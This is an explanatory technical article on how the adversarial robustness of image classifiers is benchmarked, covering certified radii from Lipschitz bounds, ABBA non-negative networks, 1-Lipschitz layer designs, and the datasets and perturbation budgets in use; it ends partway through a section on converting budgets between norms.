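# Image benchmarks for testing the robustness of non-negative and Lipschitz-controlled networks

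## What does a robustness test of an image classifier measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". A robustness test measures how well it keeps returning the right class when someone deliberately makes small changes to the picture. Researchers run these tests on public collections of labelled images. They can attack the classifier or try to prove that no attack up to a given size will work. Such a proof takes little computation for neural networks with a known limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input. The smallest such limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, and any computed number at least as large is a Lipschitz bound. Some designers obtain a useful bound by keeping most of the weights zero or positive, as in ABBA networks. Others constrain every layer so that the whole network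 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

A classifier is a function F that turns one list of numbers into another. Its input for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 values, three per pixel, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to 0–1. Its output is one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, describes the function only at those images. The network can misclassify images very close to them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that small additive changes to an input can produce large changes in the output of a deep network's last layer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

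Random noise is a poor way to find inputs that make a classifier fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search may find one immediately. Robustness tests therefore measure how a classifier performs under the worst change within some limit, which needs to be stated.

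### The threat model

Carlini and colleagues want every test to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In the tests discussed here, the attacker wants the network to predict any wrong class. The attacks are white-box, which means that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, the directions in which the scores change fastest. This deliberately pessimistic assumption is borrowed from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy has the algorithm. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but one that withstands less-informed attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

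The test limits the attacker's changes to an image using a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest norm allowed. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value.

A common attack budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm. It lets an attacker change one of an image's 3,072 values by 36 of the 255 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each, since √1296 = 36. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by one level at once, but no value by two levels. Changing every value by one level has an ℓ2 length of about 0.217, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.141. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids,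 so a robustness figure can't be compared with others unless its norm and ε are given.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small in either norm. They could rotate the picture, for example. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but defend them as exact enough to support careful work. They add that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Passing the test, however, is evidence of robustness only to the kind of change tested.

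### Robust accuracy and its two estimates

With the threat model fixed, the quantity under test has an exact definition. A classifier is ε-robust at an image if it gives the same class to every input within distance ε of that image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs on which the classifier is both correct and ε-robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz bounds, write it as

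Acc(f, ε) = P( f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X ),

where f is the classifier and (X, Y) is a randomly drawn image with its true label. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

Robust accuracy can rarely be computed exactly. Nobody can check every input within ε of a picture one by one. Complete verification is a procedure that always settles whether a network is ε-robust at a given input, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete for common networks. In practice, that rules it out for networks of interesting size. Testers also have only a finite set of images, not the full distribution. They therefore estimate robust accuracy on that set from above and below.

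An attack searches the permitted changes to an image for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the network may be robust there, or the search may have been too weak. Accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two is unknown. Carlini and colleagues write that later work quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concludes that a strong defence has to hold against future attacks within the threat model as well as existing ones, and a list of failed attacks cannot show that it will.

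A certificate is a radius around an image within which the prediction provably cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. If the proof and the code behind it are sound, certified accuracy is a lower estimate of the network's accuracy under perturbations of size up to ε, because the method may fail to certify some images on which the network is robust.

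In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. They compared a network with standard training to their GloRo Net, whose training penalises predictions that can't be certified using the network's own Lipschitz bound. The attack was projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in repeated small steps. The standard network scored 85.7% on clean images, 31.9% under attack and 0.0% certified; the GloRo Net scored 77.0%, 69.2% and 58.4%. The differences between each network's scores divide the test images into four groups.

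| Share of test images | Standard network | GloRo Net |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 53.8% | 7.8% |
| Correct, neither broken nor proved | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| Correct and proved robust | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The third row shows the uncertainty in each network's robust accuracy. On these images, the standard network's robust accuracy lies between 0% and 31.9%; its certified accuracy of zero does not show that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The GloRo Net's robust accuracy lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. Because the two ranges do not overlap, no stronger attack or tighter proof could reverse the order of the networks at this budget. The GloRo Net leads by at least 26.5 points, but its clean accuracy is 8.7 points lower. These results apply only to the test images; as Carlini and colleagues point out, proofs of this type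 cover specific examples and do not establish what happens at any other image.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of the score function F, in the ℓ2 norm, is the smallest L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It caps the movement of the whole list of scores. To turn this cap into a safe distance, one more quantity is necessary: the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes.

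Suppose that the attacker adds a change δ to the image. For the prediction to flip, some rival class has to catch up with the predicted class. Let a be the fall in the predicted class's score and b the rise in the rival's, so that the gap between them shrinks by a + b. The Lipschitz condition gives √(a² + b²) ≤ L·‖δ‖₂. Under that constraint the sum a + b is largest when the two movements are equal, each L·‖δ‖₂/√2, and it then comes to √2·L·‖δ‖₂. As long as this amount is smaller than the margin, the rival cannot catch up. The other classes start further behind than the runner-up, so the same argument covers them. Hence

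certified radius = margin / (√2 × L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the formula with a similar argument in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented what they described as the first formal guarantees of this kind, which give a lower bound for each input on the change needed to alter the decision. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace L, because overestimating L shrinks the radius but leaves the proof valid. If a network ends in a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, the formula applies to the scores before the softmax.

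Suppose the Lipschitz bound L is 1 and the perturbation budget ε is 36/255, about 0.141. The margin then has to exceed √2 × 0.141, or about 0.200. If "cat" scores 0.70 and the runner-up 0.40, the margin is 0.30 and the certified radius is 0.212, so the image is certified at this budget. If the runner-up scores 0.55 instead, the margin is 0.15 and the radius is 0.106. The image then counts as a failure in certified accuracy, even though it may well be robust at 0.141. If L were 10, the network would need a margin of about 2.0.

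There are other versions of the formula. Tsuzuku and colleagues also bound the difference between each pair of class scores directly, using the last layer's weights, which removes the √2. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) likewise compare two classes at a time, compute a radius for each comparison, and take the smallest. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives margin/(2L) for the ℓ∞ norm, where L is the Lipschitz constant in that norm. The 2 replaces √2 because both scores can change by the full L·‖δ‖∞. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the margin argument for general norms.

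Dividing the radius of an ℓ2 certificate by the square root of the number of pixel values converts it into an ℓ∞ certificate, but a weak one. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a median certified ℓ2 radius of 1.02 for a small network, which came to only 0.036 in ℓ∞. They note that a method built for the ℓ∞ norm, which needs more computation, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same network.

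### Stable predictions, correct predictions and the margin

As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies a cat as a dog by a wide margin, the formula gives a large radius within which the prediction remains "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust for every ε, but its certified accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

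A small Lipschitz constant L also shows nothing about robustness by itself. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides L and every margin by 1,000, but the predictions and certified radii stay the same. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves a more general result for two classes: for practically any classifier, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 makes the same decisions. The constraint limits the slope of the scores but not the shape of the decision boundary. The certified radius depends on the margin relative to L, and a network has to learn large margins during training.

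A large margin is equally uninformative when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For a ResNet-56, a standard deep network, the margin is 10.2 at the image and drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. By the formula, any valid Lipschitz bound for that network must be at least roughly 100. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

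### Why networks with known Lipschitz bounds suit the test

Ordinary feed-forward networks also have Lipschitz constants, but the simple way to bound them, multiplying the constants of the layers, usually gives a number too large to certify anything useful. When designers build or train a network to keep that product small, certifying an image takes one forward pass, which also produces the prediction, and then dividing the difference between the two highest scores by a Lipschitz bound. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in under half a second. Randomized smoothing, which certifies with high probability by classifying many noisy copies of each picture, needed more than ten hours for the same images. Testers can thus compare the attack result with the certificate for every image at every budget and measure the gap between them. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this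 for single images. In a network without their training method, the median adversarial change that an attack found had length 0.97 and the median certified radius was 0.012, a factor of about 80. With their training, the median ratio was 1.72. Part of the remaining gap arises because the bound is loose. Leino and colleagues estimate that if the true Lipschitz constant of their CIFAR-10 network were as low as the steepest slope they could find, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%, which would settle more than half of the undecided images in the table above.

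## How do these networks get a known Lipschitz bound?

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. The resulting numbers are called the layer's units, and an activation then changes them, usually one at a time. The most common activation, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

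In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its matrix, ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector. The bias doesn't affect the constant because it cancels in the difference between two outputs. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each layer can multiply the size of a change in its input by at most that layer's constant, so the product of the spectral norms, ‖Wₘ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖, is a Lipschitz bound for a network of m layers. Designers of non-negative networks replace this product with a tighter bound, while designers of 1-Lipschitz networks keep it but hold every factor at 1 or less.

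### Why the product of norms is loose

Suppose one layer multiplies by diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate, and the next multiplies by diag(1, 2), which doubles the second. Each matrix has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together double both coordinates, so the combined matrix has norm 2. The product of the norms is exact only if the direction the first layer stretches most comes out as the direction the second stretches most. The error compounds with depth. Ten such pairs in a row stretch a vector by a factor of 1,024, while the product of their norms is over a million.

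Activations complicate this, because each ReLU unit may pass on a change in its input fully, partly or not at all. For a network of three linear layers with ReLU between them, the difference between the outputs at two inputs x and x′ is

F(x′) − F(x) = W₃ Λ₂ W₂ Λ₁ W₁ (x′ − x),

where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal matrices whose entries, between 0 and 1, are the fractions that the units pass on. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, prove that it is enough to consider entries of exactly 0 or 1. The largest norm of W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁ over all these on/off patterns is a valid Lipschitz bound. It is never larger than the product of the three norms and never smaller than ‖W₃W₂W₁‖, the norm with every unit on.

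Combettes and Pesquet computed the on/off bound for 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. It averaged 45% of the product of norms. Computing it requires checking 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns even for a network this small, and each additional hidden unit doubles the number. They also derive a bound that takes less computation, using the fact that ReLU is the average of two functions, z and |z|. For two layers this bound is ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖), and for their three-layer networks it averaged 67% of the product of norms.

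### What non-negative weights change

Each entry of the matrix W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁ is a sum over all the paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Switching a unit off removes the paths through it. If no weight is negative, no path contributes a negative amount, so removing paths can only lower the entries. Lowering the entries of a non-negative matrix, as long as none falls below zero, can't raise its spectral norm, because some vector without negative entries always achieves the greatest stretch. The worst pattern is therefore the one with every unit on, and the search over patterns is unnecessary. As Combettes and Pesquet prove for any number of layers,

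‖Wₘ ⋯ W₁‖

is then a valid Lipschitz bound. Computing it takes one matrix product and one norm.

For ReLU networks, this bound is usually the exact Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Wherever every unit is active, the network multiplies its input by Wₘ⋯W₁ and adds a constant, so its steepest slope there equals the bound. If every hidden unit has at least one positive incoming weight, large enough positive inputs outweigh any negative biases and activate every unit. Such inputs may lie outside the 0–1 range of pixel values, so the bound can still be loose for actual images.

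With signed weights the argument fails, and ‖Wₘ⋯W₁‖ may be too small. The absolute value function shows this:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The function |x| can be written as a two-layer ReLU network whose first matrix W₁ is the column (1, −1) and whose second matrix W₂ is the row (1, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product W₂W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, because the two paths would cancel if both units were on, and they are never on together. A certificate that divided by the norm of W₂W₁ would give an infinite safe distance. The product of the two norms, √2 × √2 = 2, is a valid bound but twice the true constant. The Combettes and Pesquet bound that takes less compute gives ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact here.

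The non-negative result also depends on the activation acting on each unit separately. Combettes and Pesquet construct a two-layer network with strictly positive weights and an activation that mixes its two units. The product of its weight matrices has norm about 54.7, but the network amplifies one small input change by a factor of about 58.2.

A network with both positive and negative weights can also qualify. It does if we can assign a sign to every unit, with the same sign for all inputs, so that each weight's sign is the product of the signs of the two units it connects. All paths to a given output then have the same sign and can't cancel.

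### What non-negative weights cost

A network with only non-negative weights and ReLU activations can't compute |x|, because its outputs are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers them. In an image classifier, brightening a pixel can raise the score of "seven" but can't lower the score of "one". The prediction may still change, since the two scores can rise by different amounts. The outputs are also convex, so their slope never decreases as an input increases, and the network can't reproduce a function that rises and then levels off.

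The convexity comes from pairing non-negative weights with ReLU. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function. A negative weight on each side of a ReLU turns it into min(z, 0), which caps values at zero, whereas ReLU raises negative values to zero. Combining the two produces functions that level off. These networks meet the sign condition of Combettes and Pesquet if the layers take alternating signs, so the norm of the multiplied matrices is still a valid bound. They are still monotone, though, so they cannot approximate |x|.

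### ABBA networks

To compute non-monotone functions, a network has to subtract somewhere. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, confines subtraction to the first and last linear layers. The inner layers have non-negative weight matrices in the block form

[ A B ]
[ B A ],

which gives ABBA networks their name.

The construction works by carrying every value together with its negative. To convert an ordinary signed network, the first layer turns the input x into the pair (x, −x). Each signed matrix W splits into a positive part W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and sets the others to zero, and a negative part W⁻, which holds the sizes of the negative entries, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. With A = W⁺ and B = W⁻, the top half of the layer's output is

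W⁺x + W⁻(−x) = Wx,

and the bottom half is W⁻x + W⁺(−x) = −Wx. The layer has multiplied by a signed matrix using only non-negative weights, and its output is again a pair of opposites. The bias enters as b in the top half and −b in the bottom half.

The activation has to preserve the pairing too. An odd activation such as tanh does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU lacks this symmetry, but the pairing still holds if the bottom half uses min(z, 0) instead. The last layer recovers the original output by taking half the difference between the two halves. Every ordinary signed network therefore has a non-negative ABBA version that computes the same function. Ordinary networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so non-negative ABBA networks can too. In Neacșu's image tests, ABBA networks were more accurate than fully non-negative networks on all four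 datasets.

The block form also simplifies the bound. Multiplying two ABBA matrices gives another ABBA matrix, and the sum A + B for the product is the product of the two sums. When A and B are non-negative, the norm of the whole block matrix equals ‖A + B‖, so all the calculations can use matrices half as wide and half as tall. Neacșu's bound for the network is the norm of the product of these sums, multiplied by the norms of the first and last layers. In a converted network, A + B is W⁺ + W⁻ = |W|, the matrix of absolute values. The norms of the first and last layers are √2 and 1/√2 and cancel, which leaves

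‖ |Wₘ| ⋯ |W₁| ‖.

For the absolute value network this gives (1, 1) times (1, 1), or 2, which is no better than the product of norms. The true constant is 1. The conversion can even give a worse bound than the product of norms. A rotation by 45 degrees changes no lengths, so ten such rotations have a product of norms of 1. The matrix of absolute values of one rotation has norm √2, so the conversion gives a bound of 32 for ten. Combettes and Pesquet had already proved that the same expression bounds any signed network with activations that act on each unit separately, without rewriting it in ABBA form. The advantage of ABBA networks therefore has to come from controlling the bound during training, so that they learn weights that keep it small.

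The block matrix has four blocks, but A and B each fill two of them, so an ABBA layer stores only twice as many weights as an ordinary layer of the same width. Neacșu names this increase as a main obstacle to deep ABBA networks.

### Convolutional layers

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Each layer has one kernel for every pair of input and output channels. A colour picture has three input channels. A convolution from 32 to 64 channels on a 32-by-32 picture, written as an ordinary matrix, has 65,536 rows and 32,768 columns.

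This large matrix isn't needed when the weights are non-negative. Suppose the stride is 1, so the kernels visit every pixel position. Summing the entries of each kernel gives a matrix K with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. In the example, K is only 64 by 32, whatever the size of the picture. Neacșu derives a bound that reduces to ‖Kₘ⋯K₁‖ for a non-negative convolutional network with stride 1 throughout, where Kᵢ is the matrix K for layer i. Larger strides require splitting each kernel's entries into several groups before summing.

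Two one-dimensional filters show why the signs matter. The filter (1, 1) adds neighbouring values. It doubles a constant signal and amplifies no other signal by more, so its norm is 2, the sum of its entries. The filter (1, −1) subtracts neighbouring values. Its entries sum to 0, and it turns a constant signal into zero, but it doubles the size of a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, so the sum of its entries is not its norm.

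For ABBA networks, K contains the summed kernels of A + B. Neacșu's bound here multiplies the norms of the separate layers, ‖Kₘ‖ × … × ‖K₁‖, and then multiplies the result by the norms of the first and last layers. It is therefore loose in the same way as in the diag(2, 1) example, but the bound for fully connected ABBA layers avoids this looseness.

### Training with a projection

A valid bound is useful only if training keeps it small. Neacșu trains ABBA networks with a projected version of Adam, a standard training algorithm that uses running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to set the size of each step. After an ordinary Adam step, some weights may be negative or the bound may exceed its target. The algorithm then projects each layer by replacing its weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints.

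Setting negative weights to zero is enough to enforce non-negativity. Limiting the norm of the product of the weight matrices is harder because it involves all the layers at once. For fully non-negative networks, Neacșu updates one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, so the limit becomes ‖A W B‖ ≤ ϑ, where W is the weight matrix of the layer being updated, A and B are the products of the weight matrices after and before it, and ϑ is the target bound. Projecting exactly onto both constraints requires an iterative algorithm that computes a singular value decomposition, a slow matrix factorisation, at every iteration. Neacșu calls the longer training time one of the method's main limitations.

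Approximate projections are faster, but they gave looser control in a test on networks that recognise seven hand gestures from electrical signals in the forearm muscles. At 95% accuracy, the Lipschitz bound was 0.95 with the exact projection and 5.68 with the approximate one. All else being equal, the higher bound means certified radii about six times smaller. With either projection, anyone can recompute the bound from the final weights, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went.

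### Signed layers with a constant of at most 1

Designers who want signed weights in every layer usually return to the product of norms and keep each norm at 1 or less, so the product is at most 1 at any depth. The product is also exact for the linear part of the network if every weight matrix W is orthogonal (WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix). An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another, and misalignment between layers cannot make the product too large.

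Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether each imposes the constraint in the training loss, in the layer itself or in the algorithm that updates the weights.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, constrain W by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty is proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F, the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so three steps take a value of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997.

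The penalty adds no parameters, but in practice it gives no strict guarantee. Training has time for only a few of these steps after each weight update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. Small violations compound with depth. If each of 20 layers ended up with a norm of 1.05, the product would be about 2.65, and a valid certificate would have to divide every margin by that additional factor.

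Layer parameterisations remove the competition between the two losses. The training algorithm adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula converts them into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for every value of θ. One such formula is the Cayley transform,

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, with S = θ − θᵀ,

which always gives an orthogonal matrix. If θ is a 2-by-2 matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top right corner, W is a rotation by 90 degrees. AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layers, has a formula without a matrix inverse:

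W = θ D⁻¹ᐟ², where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ.

AOL divides each column of the parameter matrix θ by a number that grows with the column's length and its overlap with the other columns. For θ = diag(2, 1), the columns don't overlap, so AOL divides them by their lengths, 2 and 1, and the result is the identity matrix. When columns do overlap, AOL still guarantees a norm of at most 1 but shrinks some directions.

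The table lists the main parameterisations. The costs follow from the formulas and from the account by Brau and colleagues.

| Layer | How the parameters become a layer | What holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divides the weights by an estimate of their spectral norm | Largest singular value 1, if the estimate is exact | Repeated norm estimates; other directions may shrink |
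| AOL | Rescales the columns | All singular values at most 1 | Some directions shrink |
| Cayley | Applies the transform above | All singular values 1 | A matrix inverse; Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| SOC | Takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ | All singular values 1, up to the error of cutting off an infinite series | For convolutions, the series runs again on every input |
| BRO | Reflects the input across a subspace that θ determines | All singular values 1 | A smaller matrix inverse; Fourier transforms for convolutions |
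| SLL | Subtracts a rescaled ReLU term from the layer's input | The layer with its activation is 1-Lipschitz | Two multiplications by θ in each layer |

Spectral normalisation is the simplest of these methods, but it leaves the bound as loose as it was in the opening example. It turns diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) into diag(1, ½) and diag(½, 1), whose product halves every vector, although the bound is 1. The certified radii are therefore half as large as the true Lipschitz constant would allow. The usual estimate of the norm also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the bound too small.

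All the formulas add work to every training step. After training, the weights are fixed, so ordinary linear layers can store their finished matrices and run at normal speed. However, each convolutional Cayley or BRO layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse even at prediction time, because it treats the convolution as a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency.

LipNeXt, designed by Hu and colleagues, changes the training algorithm instead of the layer. Its matrices start out orthogonal. Each update keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices, then moves the weights along that surface instead of in a straight line. In exact arithmetic, the weights stay on the surface, so the layers are 1-Lipschitz throughout training. The extra computation happens during the weight update, and the forward pass uses the matrices as they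 are.

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this type that works directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no learned kernels. Each layer multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts values to neighbouring positions in a fixed way, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The shift preserves length because it only rearranges values. Over many layers, information still spreads across the image, much as it does through a stack of small convolutions.

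### What 1-Lipschitz layers can represent

A norm limit on every layer makes the network less expressive, as well as adding computation. To fit the two-layer formula for |x| under the limit, a designer has to divide both matrices by √2, so the network computes |x|/2. The bound is still 1, so the network uses only half of the permitted slope and loses half of the margin. Brau and colleagues report a general result by Anil and colleagues that plain ReLU networks with norm limits can't represent the absolute value without losing slope in this way.

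Designers can avoid the loss by changing the activation. GroupSort splits the units into small groups and sorts the values in each, which preserves the length of the vector. For example, sorting (x, −x)/√2 in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the row (1, −1)/√2 then gives |x| with its full slope. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with one output, but Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses constraints in the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't transfer directly to ℓ2.

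Another remedy is a residual layer, such as SLL, which adds a correction to its input. With a single unit, θ = 1 and no bias, SLL computes x − 2·relu(x) = −|x|, again with the full slope of ±1. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate every single-output function with the same limit. The networks may need to grow in width and depth, but a fixed width is enough if norm-limited linear maps are placed between the residual layers. An image classifier has one output per class, and according to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether these results extend to several outputs.

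None of these methods applies to standard attention, the central operation in transformer networks. Attention multiplies parts of its input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers with finite Lipschitz constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

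## Which image datasets are used, and what can each show?

ABBA networks and LipNeXt, a recent 1-Lipschitz network, have been tested on different datasets, so their scores can't be compared directly. Neacșu tested ABBA networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags), a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, or RPS (hands making the game's three signs), and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, which contain photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Some studies of Lipschitz-controlled networks also use SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers.

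The table describes the standard version of each dataset. Grey images have one value per pixel instead of three.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training / test images | Customary budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | ℓ2: 1.58; ℓ∞: 0.1, 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | None fixed |
| RPS (original) | 3 | 300 × 300, colour | 2,520 / 372 | None fixed |
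| CelebA | 2 per attribute | 218 × 178, colour | 162,770 / 19,962 | None fixed |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 73,257 / 26,032 | Vary between studies |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | ℓ2: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255; ℓ∞: 2/255, 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | ℓ2: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64, colour | 100,000 / 10,000 | ℓ2: 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
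| ImageNet | 1,000 | usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | ℓ2: 36/255, 1 |

The counts in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows add up to the totals of 70,000 and 60,000 images in Hajri's (2021) lecture slides. For Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the second count is the official validation set. Researchers report results on this set because the organisers keep the test labels private. A team that also uses the validation images to choose its training settings will get scores that are somewhat too high.

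### The RPS and CelebA tasks

The original RPS images are computer-generated hands on a white background. Neacșu's thesis summary does not describe how the variant differs from the original or give the number of images in each part. The ABBA network's published accuracy was 99.08%, which a single run on 372 test images could not produce, since 368 correct answers make 98.92% and 369 make 99.19%. Either the test set had a different size or the figure is an average over several runs.

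CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, according to the programming exercise *face retrieval 1*. Neacșu's summary describes the task as binary classification but doesn't name the attribute or give the share of faces that have it. That share determines the baseline a classifier must beat, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If 5% of the faces had the attribute, a program that always answered "no" would have a clean accuracy of 95%, and the same certified accuracy at every perturbation budget.

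Such a lopsided attribute is unlikely, because the fully non-negative network reached only 61.04% on CelebA in the same tests. By adjusting the biases in the last layer, training can usually at least match the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, so that answer was probably correct for not much more than 61% of the test faces. The ABBA network's accuracy of about 90% would then be well above this baseline. This inference relies on one poorly performing network, though, and the actual rate would confirm or refute it.

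### Where the customary budgets come from

Two of the ℓ2 budgets look like conversions of ℓ∞ budgets. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and 0.1 × √(784/π) = 1.58. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, and (2/255) × √(1024/π) = 36.1/255. Two such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

An ℓ∞ budget allows any change within a cube around the image, and an ℓ2 budget allows any change within a ball. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the largest ball that fits inside the cube has radius 0.1, and the smallest ball that contains the cube has radius 2.8. A ball with the same volume as the cube has radius 1.36, so a radius of 1.58 roughly matches the cube's size. The match is poorer on CIFAR-10 because the formula counts pixels, and an attacker can change three values in each pixel. Counting all 3,072 values would have given a radius of 62.5/255.

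The budgets 72/255 and 108/255 are two and three times 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe 36/255 as the usual choice for Lipschitz-based methods and 1 as the usual choice for randomized smoothing. They trained separate LipNeXt networks for these two budgets on ImageNet, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. The ImageNet scores at 36/255 and 1 therefore come from different networks and don't show how one network's certified accuracy falls as ε grows.

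The ℓ∞ budgets are more common in research on adversarial training and on certification by other methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains networks against ℓ∞ changes, but notes that Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing are most effective in the ℓ2 norm. This explains why most tests of 1-Lipschitz networks use ℓ2 budgets.

These derivations don't use measurements of human vision, and neither norm closely matches how visible a change is. An ℓ2 budget of 1.58 lets an attacker turn two black MNIST pixels fully white, which is a change of length √2, or about 1.41. The white pixels would be easy to see, though the digit would stay readable. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 of the 255 levels is much harder to notice, but has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than 12 times the budget of 36/255. The budgets are easier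 to defend as limits that keep changes too small to alter what an image shows. Most of them are very cautious by that standard, and a network that passes at 36/255 may still fail on changes that no person would notice.

### Converting a budget from one norm to the other

For an image with d values, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

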